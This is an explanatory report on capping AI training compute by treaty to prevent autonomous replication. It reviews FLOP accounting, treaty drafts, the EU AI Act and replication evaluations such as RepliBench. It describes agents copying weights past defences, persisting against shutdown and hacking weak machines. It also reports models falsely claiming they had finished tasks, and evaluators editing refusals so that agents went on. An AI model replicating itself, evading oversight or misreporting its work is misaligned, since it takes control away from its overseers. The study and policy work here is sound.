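# Setting an international training-compute cap to block AI systems that can copy and sustain themselves

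## What are autonomous replication and a training-compute cap?

Developers train an AI model by running many specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the numbers inside the model until it performs well. A training-compute cap is a legal ban on using more than a stated number of arithmetic operations to train a model. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is the ability of an AI agent to acquire resources, make working copies of itself and cope with new obstacles without human help. The proposal is to find the amount of training at which models could keep themselves going without human support, and to ban any training above it by international agreement. The limits in existing treaty proposals are aimed mainly at superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks, so a limit set to block replication needs a separate justification.

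### From a file of numbers to an agent

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and correcting them repeatedly. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). After training, the weights are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the file. At its simplest, replication means copying the file to another machine and running the model there.

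Inference means running a trained model to produce output. It takes electricity, chips with enough memory to hold the weights, and some arithmetic for every token, the word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that each token takes about 2 operations per parameter in use, plus the work of fetching the weights from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, a tiny fraction of the number needed to train it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training OpenAI's older model GPT-3 took a trillion times as many operations as a single inference. A popular model can still use more compute over its lifetime in inference than in training, because it answers so many requests. But a new copy doesn't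 have to repeat the training, so it needs only the resources to run on its machine.

A model by itself only takes in text and produces more text. Scaffolding is software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop so it can act as an agent. In 2023 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, built four agents this way from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Their scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions, and the model writes out some reasoning and its next action. The scaffolding then carries out the action, for instance by running a command on a virtual machine, operating a text-based browser or giving a subtask to a new instance of the model. It adds the action and the outcome to the prompt and repeats the process. None of this changes the model's weights, so an engineer can get more out of a model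 by improving the scaffolding, without using any training compute.

Kinniment and her co-authors worked at ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became the independent organisation METR. They defined ARA as the ability of such agents to "acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to novel challenges" in the wild. That covers earning money, using it to get computing power, installing weights and scaffolding on new machines, and changing course when a plan fails. Moving a file is much easier than finding hardware to run it on, month after month, while other people may be trying to switch it off. The agents of 2023 came nowhere near sustaining themselves in this way.

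### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Pistillo and colleagues compare it to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, to the car's speed.

For a "dense" model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a short rule gives a good approximation:

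C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The 6 has a simple origin. Passing one token forward through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, which makes 4 more. The European Commission (2025) gives the same rule, with P in place of N, in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI models. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

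6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many parallel blocks and a routing step that sends each token through only a few of them. N then stands for the active parameters, those used for a given token. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from training, counts these as the shared parameters plus the selected experts, with a correction for the routing. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters, 30 billion of them active, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than half the figure for the dense model above, although the file of weights is about fourteen times as large. A cap in FLOP therefore doesn't directly limit the size of a model.

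A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. The Commission multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, by each chip's peak speed and by the share of that peak the chips reach. One of its examples uses Nvidia H100s running at 50% of their peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would need roughly 3.5 million chip-hours, or about five months on 1,000 H100s. Having two methods helps enforcement because an inspector can check one against the other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both.

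There is less agreement on which compute to count than on how to measure it. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase, and omit post-training, the further training that follows it. The Commission asks developers of the largest models to also count fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discard. But when developers use a "parent" model to train a smaller one, a technique known as distillation, they may leave out the compute used to train the parent. This would be a serious omission for a cap, because a small, lawful model could gain skills from a large one trained before the cap took effect.

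The unit of compute needs a careful definition because chips perform more operations per second when the numbers have fewer digits. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that definition would exempt most of the arithmetic in a large modern training run, because it uses 16 bits or fewer.

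### Why treaty designers reach for compute

A treaty against dangerous capabilities would ideally limit the capabilities themselves. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* limits training compute instead, because a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then the model may be impossible to contain. Training compute can be known earlier because the developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training data in advance and has to book the chips. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that the model will cross a given compute threshold.

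A training-compute cap is also attractive because chips are physical objects, which are easier to track than ideas or data that can cross borders unnoticed. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that they come from a concentrated supply chain, and that frontier training takes thousands of them. Authorities could find existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory and monitor how their owners use them. The MIRI draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility.

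A lower cap is harder to enforce because training runs near it need fewer chips. According to MIRI, a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips is much harder to notice than one of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips. MIRI also concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. If training a system that can replicate autonomously turns out to need little compute, the cap would have to be set at the level where chips are hardest to count.

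### A cap and a reporting threshold

Most compute limits that governments have adopted so far are reporting thresholds rather than caps. A developer who passes the threshold takes on duties such as notification or testing, but may still train the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP may pose systemic risk, and requires the developer to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Pistillo and colleagues defend such thresholds as a way to pick out models for further scrutiny, and warn against treating the number as an end in itself.

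A cap forbids training above a set amount of compute. The same text can also regulate training below the cap. Miotti's draft would ban systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21, while the MIRI draft has a ban at the same level and requires approval and monitoring from 10^22. The 70-billion-parameter model, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal under both drafts. In the EU, it falls below the threshold for presumed systemic risk but exceeds 10^23 FLOP, the level that the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

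Setting the number wrong also has different consequences for a reporting threshold and a cap. If a reporting threshold is too low, some developers do unnecessary paperwork, and if it is too high, the Commission can still designate a model on other grounds. A cap that is too low denies everyone the models it blocks, and one that is too high lets somebody build a system the treaty is meant to prevent. There is also pressure to revise the two numbers in opposite directions. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's reporting threshold to 10^26 FLOP, so that regulators with limited staff can concentrate on the ten to twenty most advanced models. Miotti expects a cap to need lowering over time, because better algorithms get the same capability out of less compute. A legislator therefore cannot simply turn a workable reporting threshold into a ban at the same figure.

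### Four claims behind the proposal

A cap to block autonomous replication makes sense only if four things are true.

1. The capability is dangerous enough to justify a worldwide ban. Kinniment and colleagues argued that once copies can multiply outside human control, one has to consider what thousands or millions of them could do with years of running time. The online essay *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* goes further, calling full ARA a point of no return and asking for a nonproliferation treaty. A reader's reply to the essay disputes this. On that view, agents of roughly human ability would live at the fringes of society, under constant attack and with far less compute than the leading laboratories, and misaligned models that people deploy on purpose are a bigger worry.

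2. The capability appears at an identifiable level of training compute. This is a demanding claim. MIRI's drafting team admits that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to produce any dangerous capability of note. Erben and colleagues find that compute tracks average performance over many tasks only weakly, and is not a reliable guide to performance on a single task. ARA combines several quite specific skills, so the level may turn out to be a wide band. It must also lie above the models that people already have, since the MIRI draft would let them go on using models trained before the agreement.

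3. Nobody can raise a model from below that level to the capability by other means. Kinniment and colleagues warned in 2023 that fine-tuning and better scaffolding could both produce more dangerous agents from the same base model. Research from that year, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, found that many improvements after pre-training were worth as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. Suppose replication normally takes 10^25 FLOP. A twentyfold gain would then bring a model of 5 × 10^23 FLOP up to the mark, and a safe cap would have to sit below that lower figure. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, but scaffolding uses no training compute and escapes any limit of this sort.

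4. No cheaper measure would do. A cap also stops models that would never have replicated, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. One alternative is to let developers train above a reporting threshold on condition that they test for replication and guard the weights. MIRI's objection is that such tests may come too late, and it has most force when testing waits until training is over. Kinniment and colleagues had already suggested evaluating models at intermediate points during pre-training. If those tests were reliable, a developer could stop a run as the warning signs appeared, and a treaty could require that without fixing one number for every model.

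## Which proposals would cap training compute, and to prevent what?

The main treaty drafts would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. They are meant to prevent superintelligence, or human extinction more generally. None of their published reasoning bases the limit on how much training a model needs before it can replicate on its own. Scientists and governments have named replication as a danger in other documents, but none of these caps training compute. Only the EU's AI Act includes a compute threshold, and it triggers a reporting requirement.

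### Two drafts with a ban at 10^24 FLOP

Miotti published his treaty draft in 2023 and revised it in 2025. He wants to reduce the risks of advanced AI in general, and he combines the cap with emergency plans, protection for whistleblowers and a commitment to avoid an arms race. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews international proposals from 2023 onwards. Of the proposals it compares, Miotti's starts regulating at the lowest threshold, 10^21 FLOP. The review also describes a companion paper on extinction risks, in which Miotti and Akash Wasil propose that only one international institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium, be allowed to develop models above 10^24 FLOP. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks.) The treaty's parties would meet at least once a year to review the threshold.

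The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets its main limit at the same level. Its lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training also covers all further training of models that existed before the agreement. The draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If a developer exceeded the limits without permission, the parties would presume that the aim was to build superintelligence, so an inspector wouldn't have to show that a given model came anywhere near that capability.

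Scher and colleagues based their limit of 10^24 FLOP on existing models. In 2025 some models near the state of the art had used only a few times as much: about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues did not expect models below the limit to be dangerous with the algorithms of mid-2025. They also wanted a buffer, because better algorithms and data would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time a treaty took effect. The limit therefore rests on a judgment about how dangerous models trained with that much compute are overall, plus a safety margin of unstated size, rather than on tests for any particular ability.

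The draft sets its two lower limits for more practical reasons. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody could stop people from running these models, but they think a treaty could stop large modifications, so they set the post-training limit at 10^23 FLOP. Monitoring begins at 10^22 FLOP because hobbyists are unlikely to reach that level by accident. A run of this size would take about a week on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, while the same chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Because the chip and training limits are linked in this way, a treaty that lowered one would probably have to lower the other.

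MIRI's researchers have also published a version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same limits, and in its preamble the parties declare their alarm that superintelligence would lead to everyone's death. The drafters ask readers to treat their figures "only as guesses". They think a real treaty might leave such figures out of its main text and settle them separately, as governments did with the details of nuclear inspections.

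Both versions also close a gap in Miotti's definition of FLOP, which covers 32-bit operations. A developer would count total operations in whatever format the chips used, or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so switching to shorter numbers would give no advantage.

Arms control treaties have used fixed numerical limits before. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They argue that a numerical limit prevents disputes over what qualitative language means. They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have. These treaties support the use of a numerical cap more than the specific number chosen for it. Training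 compute only roughly indicates what a model can do, whereas a bomb's yield directly measures its destructive power.

The MIRI scheme could still address replication without changing its main limit. The agreement's technical body could examine models during the smaller runs that need approval, and pause a run or a whole class of runs if it found worrying capabilities or behaviour. Signs of autonomous replication would be an obvious reason to do so. However, Scher and colleagues single out a different capability as a stopping point. They want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, since such a system could quickly produce a superintelligence.

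One of their arguments for stopping early also applies to replication. They write that once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which would take much more invasive measures. A model that can obtain hardware and copy itself would be hard to control by restricting either one.

### A cap a thousand times higher

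*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, proposes a far more permissive limit. Aguirre warns that AGI and superintelligence could concentrate power in a few companies, eliminate most cognitive jobs, create new weapons of mass destruction, lead to war between great powers, and improve themselves until people can no longer control them. The compute caps are meant mainly to prevent the last of these. He wants the United States and China each to decide against building superintelligence, then to join other countries in an agreement that all of them can verify.

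In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter on the website of the essay Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes starting with a limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any output of an AI model, and a second limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on the rate of computation while the model is running. The second limit is there because a model that complies with a training cap might still be dangerous if it ran on enough hardware to think much faster than people, or if many copies worked together.

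Aguirre counts more compute than most developers do. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* include every computation that could have affected an output. A fine-tuned model's total includes the compute of the model it started from. The compute used to train a parent model also counts, so developers can't use distillation to get around the cap. But if people train several models and discard some on their own judgment, the discarded runs don't count towards the model they keep.

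Aguirre calls total compute a very imperfect proxy for capability and risk, but one that inspectors can measure. He describes the caps as a "hard backstop" and does not derive the figures from a dangerous capability. Regulators could adjust both figures later. Below the caps, he would require developers to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

By a rough calculation, these limits would do little to stop smaller models from replicating. Reaching the training cap of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s nearly eight months at half their peak speed. Training the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 160 times less than the cap. One copy producing 100 tokens per second would use about 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per second, so roughly seven million copies would have to work together as a single system to reach the limit on running. The caps would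 block autonomous replication only if it required more than 10^27 FLOP of training.

Aguirre accepts that lawful systems could still be dangerous. He writes that a compute limit probably won't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. For systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, he would also make developers liable for any harm, even without negligence, and require approval of their safety plans before training. An agent capable of ARA would probably be highly autonomous and general, so these rules would probably apply to it if it also performed at the level of human experts.

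In a footnote, Aguirre writes that it would be wise to forbid intrinsically dangerous AI development. His examples include "self-replicating and evolving systems", systems designed to escape confinement and systems that can improve themselves autonomously. He attaches no compute figure to this ban, so it would apply to small models as well as large ones. That makes it a better fit for the danger than his cap, but harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to establish what a model can do. The footnote leaves open whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that can copy itself even though nobody designed it to.

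### Other thresholds

Scholefield and colleagues find that drafters of international agreements generally choose lower thresholds than national and regional legislators do, but the thresholds have different legal effects. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and would prohibit everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest that international regulation begin at 10^24 FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI suggests a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, combined with a model's size and expected capabilities. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose an international laboratory for development above a "tolerable" level of risk and a prohibition above an "unacceptable" one, without giving a FLOP figure for either.

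| Proposal or law | Nobody may train above | Lesser restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP, with an exception for an international consortium in the companion paper | Regulation from 10^21 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Joint laboratory only, from 10^23 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP; also 10^20 FLOP per second for running | Reporting from 10^25 |
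| EU AI Act | No ban | Notification, testing and other duties from 10^25 |

Some of these proposals address replication through testing. PauseAI, and separately Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, want the results of dangerous-capability evaluations to determine whether a developer may continue with a model. Scholefield and colleagues say the tested capabilities may include "self-proliferation", cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and others. A positive result would stop that model, whatever its training compute. This approach depends on the quality of the tests, and Scholefield and colleagues warn that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe.

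One proposal is a conditional treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and governance, and a network of national AI safety institutes could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. Because crossing the threshold would trigger audits, not an automatic halt, the treaty could address autonomous replication without anyone knowing exactly how much training produces it. The threshold would still have to be low enough to include models that might be capable of it.

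### Replication named without a compute limit

The clearest prohibition of self-replication is in a statement that Chinese and Western scientists produced in Beijing in March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It lists five red lines for AI. The first, on autonomous replication or improvement, rules out any AI system that can make copies of itself or improve itself unless people have expressly approved this and help with it. The rule covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability. The others concern power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and deception. The signatories also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, but did not specify the thresholds.

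This red line is stricter than a ban on ARA. A model that could copy itself would violate it, even if the model had never tried, and even if the copy could not pay for its hardware or survive a determined effort to shut it down. A compute cap based on the Beijing wording would probably need to be lower than one meant only to prevent copies that can sustain themselves.

Governments used weaker language two months later. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model able or inclined to evade human oversight could pose severe risks. They listed autonomous replication and adaptation without explicit human approval as one way to evade oversight, along with manipulation, deception and the circumvention of safeguards. They wanted to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations,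 so a developer could cross a threshold and still proceed if its safeguards were adequate. The statement isn't legally binding and contains no FLOP figure.

ARA has since become standard in official lists of risks. Scholefield and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, to which 33 countries contributed, lists it among nine capabilities associated with a loss of human control. The others include scheming, persuasion, cyberattacks and AI development. Its inclusion is a good reason to test for replication, but legislators can't use the list to determine whether the ability appears at 10^23 or 10^27 FLOP.

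Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, one of the introductory passages that explain the law's purposes, lists risks that international approaches have identified, including models making copies of themselves, or "self-replicating", and models training other models. The Act also sets a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Article 51 treats training compute above this level as a sign of high-impact capabilities. A developer can argue that a particular model above the threshold is an exception.

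The legislators behind the EU AI Act applied one threshold, 10^25 FLOP, to their whole list of risks, from chemical weapons to loss of control, and made no separate calculation for self-replication. In recital 111 they explain that training compute is one way to approximate a model's capabilities, and that the threshold should change as technology does. The threshold may not separate models that can copy themselves from models that can't.

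### What the numbers rest on

All of these figures depend on the observation that models tend to become more capable with more training compute, and on the assumption that more capable models are more dangerous. Legislators and treaty drafters have different reasons for where they set their caps. Scher and colleagues set theirs somewhat below the compute used to train existing models, because they would rather lose useful systems than allow a catastrophic one. Keep the Future Human proposes a cap high enough to leave most current development unaffected, and relies on liability and licensing to address the dangers below it. These choices are defensible if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, which nobody can test for in advance.

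Evaluators can test existing models for autonomous replication. A cap based on this ability would start from the least training compute used by any model that succeeded. The drafters would subtract a margin for what better post-training and scaffolding could add, and another for progress in algorithms before the next revision. They would also have to decide which level of replication to prevent, since each could lead to a different cap: a copy on a machine the agent may already use, a copy on a weakly defended machine it has broken into, or a population of copies that survives efforts to stop it.

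Such a legislator could adapt MIRI's method fairly easily, by replacing its general judgment of danger with the results of replication tests and keeping the margin. MIRI's figure of 10^24 FLOP might turn out to be low enough, too low or too high. Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP is a poor starting point unless only the very largest models prove able to replicate. His method of counting compute would be valuable for a cap at any level, though, because it prevents developers from passing a large model's skills to a small one without declaring the compute.

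## How have evaluators defined and measured autonomous replication?

Evaluators usually split autonomous replication into smaller tasks, such as renting a server or installing a model on it, and test each one separately. In 2023, agents built from leading models completed only the easiest of these tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models had success rates over 60% on a newer set. Low scores are good evidence that a model can't yet replicate, but high scores don't measure how likely it is to complete every step in a row. Anthropic and OpenAI once used replication as a threshold for stronger safeguards, but both have since stopped. A treaty that capped training just below this capability would have to define it more precisely than either company did.

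### The pilot study of 2023

Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents on 12 tasks each. Three of the agents used GPT-4. The first had very simple scaffolding, the second could delegate subtasks to fresh instances of the model, and the third had the same design as the second but used a pre-release version of GPT-4. The fourth agent used Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and could also delegate subtasks. A person graded each of the 48 runs as complete, partially complete or not complete.

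The easiest tasks were finding a password on a computer and looking up an election result on Wikipedia. Other tasks involved setting up a Bitcoin wallet, making a phone call through an online service and installing GPT-J, a small open-source language model, on a rented server. The hardest tasks included fine-tuning a model to handle longer texts and using a deceptive email to get the login details of a student who had agreed to take part. The researchers supplied the necessary accounts for most tasks because the agents often failed to open new ones.

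The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they didn't recover when something went wrong in a longer task. In the email task, one agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name, then got stuck trying to register for web hosting. Another agent had to make sure its own software would restart after a shutdown. It guessed the wrong location for the software, then issued a command that would have switched the agent off if the real program had been running on that machine.

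The researchers chose tasks that they considered easier than ARA. An agent able to replicate and adapt in messy real conditions should have solved most or all of the 12, so these agents' failures were good evidence that they were far from ARA. A perfect score would not have proved that an agent was capable of ARA. Kinniment and colleagues also said that their conclusion would not cover a next generation of models with, for example, a hundred times more effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more operations), unless someone tested those models during training.

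The study measured what the agents could do and did not assess their propensity to do it. When a model refused a step, a human overseer edited the refusal so that the agent continued. This happened ten times in the email task, or in about 6% of the agent's actions. The overseers also checked actions that would affect the outside world and simulated some of the results, but did not otherwise help the agents.

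Kinniment and colleagues combined the abilities to acquire money and computing power, make copies and adapt in one definition because they could reinforce each other. An agent's copies could spend their money on more copies or faster chips, fine-tune themselves, improve their scaffolding and perhaps train more advanced successors. This growth would probably stall if any one of the abilities were missing. For example, an agent that can copy itself but can't pay for servers depends on someone else's hardware, and one that can't change its approach gets stuck when it meets an obstacle.

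An agent can meet the ARA standard without being able to steal its own weights from its developer. The researchers deliberately left out this ability so that the standard would remain useful if the weights had already leaked. The standard therefore suits a treaty well, because the open-weight models near the lower proposed caps are already public.

Other organisations have adapted the definition. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Anthropic's version gave more weight to offensive skills, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities and deceiving people. An agent that earned money honestly and rented its own servers could meet the original definition but do badly on Anthropic's. The same study criticises the 2023 tests for testing replication only in separate parts. It identifies only three of the 12 tasks as directly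 relevant to self-replication, including writing a new agent and making it restart automatically.

### RepliBench

Two years later, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a much larger set of tests. AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a blog post introducing the benchmark, explains how its researchers chose the tasks. They adapted fault tree analysis, a method that engineers use to trace a failure back to the conditions that would cause it. Starting from an AI system that replicates across the internet, they worked backwards to the abilities it would need, and divided those abilities until each was small enough to test. They arrived at four domains:

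- obtaining resources, meaning the money or computing power to run new copies
- obtaining the model's weights from a controlled environment
- replicating onto compute, meaning installing a working copy on a new machine
- persistence, meaning keeping access to that machine and staying out of human control for long periods

The second domain covers escape, which the 2023 study had set aside. Including it makes sense for a closed model, whose developer guards the weights. But an open-weight model doesn't need to escape, so a treaty inspector who averaged the scores from all four domains could underrate its danger.

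The tasks run in a closed test environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. In one, the agent has to open an account with a cloud provider and complete simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it has to move a set of weights to a different server despite security measures of varying strength. In a task called Recursive Replication, the agent has to install a copy of itself on other machines in a network, and evaluators then check whether the copy can do the same.

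The published counts of tasks and tested models differ. In its abstract, *RepliBench* reports 86 tasks in 20 families and results for five models. In its blog post, the AI Security Institute gives the number of tasks as both 65 and 86 and says it tested seven models, but the post's chart covers only the five best. These are most likely the paper's five models. The differences don't affect the main result, which concerns only the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families and on the hardest variants of nine families.

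Those scores use a measure called pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that completes a task 10% of the time has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of failing all ten, so its pass@10 score is about 65%. A success rate of only about 7% per attempt is enough for a score of 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could therefore have been quite unreliable on many of the tasks it "passed".

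Whether ten attempts is a fair allowance depends on the step. An agent can usually retry a failed sign-up form, but if it sets off an alarm while copying weights, it may lose its access for good. A generous allowance is still sensible for a safety test, because the aim is to find out whether a model could ever do the task, and a malicious user could run the model many times.

Models did best on tasks with a well-defined interface. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, choose a server of the right size and handle cryptocurrency payments. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a simple version of the identity check that banks use, and they struggled to install agents that would keep running reliably or to get model weights past more realistic defences. The AI Security Institute expected better results on the identity check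 soon, since developers had released stronger image generators after the tests.

Some failures may have reflected unwillingness rather than inability. The institute found that some models claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, some refused after noticing they were in a simulation, and some skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. Others gave up early despite instructions to continue. A low score can therefore understate a model's ability, particularly if someone could later train the reluctance away.

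The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results over a longer period for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model in early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The institute ran each task ten times per model. The 11 evaluations cover all four domains. The best models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

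This is fast progress, but a 60% success rate doesn't mean a model had a 60% chance of replicating. The tasks are simplified versions of what an agent would have to do in the real world, where it would also have to avoid detection throughout. The figures also predate 2026's models, so they are better evidence of how quickly the skills improved than of what the newest models can do.

### From separate steps to a complete run

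RepliBench is made up of component tests, each of which checks one step of replication. An end-to-end test requires the whole sequence in one run. It is tempting to estimate the end-to-end result by multiplying the component scores. Suppose replication takes ten steps, and an agent succeeds at each of them 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and the agent gets one try at each, its chance of completing all ten is:

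0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, or 35%

An agent that looks reliable on every component test would then fail the full task about two times in three. On this calculation, component scores can rise for years before agents often complete the full task, and the completion rate then climbs steeply. Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% raises the chance of completing ten steps from 11% to 60%.

If the agent notices a failure and can retry each step once, with the same 90% chance of success, it fails a step only when both tries fail. This raises its success rate per step to 99% and its chance of completing all ten steps to about 90%. This is one reason the ability to recognise a failed strategy, which Kinniment and colleagues included in their definition, is important. Pass@10 scores already allow for ten tries, so it would be a mistake to multiply them as if they were success rates for a single attempt.

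Errors may also be correlated. Suppose that in 90 of 100 runs the agent understands the system it is working on and passes every step, while in the other ten it is confused and fails every step. A separate test of any one step would still give 90%. The end-to-end rate would also be 90%, far above the 35% from multiplying the step rates, and a second try would not help because the agent would still be confused.

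If each of the ten steps instead fails in a different tenth of the runs, every run contains a failure and the end-to-end rate is zero. So when the agent gets only one try at each step, ten scores of 90% are compatible with any end-to-end rate from 0% to 90%.

Component tests can also miss problems that arise between steps. Evaluators often give an agent a clean starting point for each task, such as a working account. In a complete run, the agent starts each step from whatever it produced in the previous one, so a small mistake in setting up a server may cause trouble only when the agent tries to run the model there. The agent also has to remember what it has done and decide what to do next, without an evaluator marking the end of each step.

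According to the AI Security Institute, a model that can't perform every component task in its benchmark probably can't replicate autonomously in the way the researchers envisage, but a model that can perform them all may still fail at the whole sequence. Developers can therefore use a poor result in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. From a good result, an inspector can conclude only that an end-to-end test is now necessary.

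### Three levels of replication

Evaluators have no common scale for how difficult an act of replication is. The three levels that a cap might target make the tests easier to compare, though they are not an official standard.

1. The agent copies itself to a machine that it may already use. It needs to move the weights and scaffolding and get the new copy running.
2. The agent copies itself by breaking into a weakly defended machine. It has to gain access before it can install the copy.
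3. The agent's copies survive and spread indefinitely against resistance. They need a continuing supply of money or hardware, and have to replace copies that people find and shut down.

The third level is closest to ARA as Kinniment and colleagues defined it. The first two are much narrower, and an agent could reach either without being able to keep itself running for a week.

| Test | Type | Place on the three levels |
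|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Component | Pieces of all three, from installing a model on a rented server to restarting after a shutdown |
| *RepliBench* | Component | Mainly pieces of levels one and three, including copying across a network, raising money and persistence |
| *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* | End-to-end | Level one |
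| Palisade Research's experiments of 2026 | End-to-end | Level two |

The last row refers to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which used deliberately vulnerable machines with no further layers of defence. None of the four studies tested level three end to end. The 2023 study and RepliBench both include parts of it, but being able to restart a program or pay for a server does not show that an agent could outlast people trying to remove it.

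The levels also help separate disagreements about danger from disagreements about evidence. The red line that scientists agreed on in Beijing falls at level one, while someone who considers replication dangerous only when nobody can stop it would draw the line at level three. People with these two views could accept the same test results and still want very different caps.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI used replication as a threshold

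Two leading developers wrote replication into their safety policies in 2023. Anthropic's policy defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at higher levels. In the first version, from September 2023, one trigger for ASL-3 was that a model "shows early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong. ASL-3 requires better protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by criminals and other non-state attackers.

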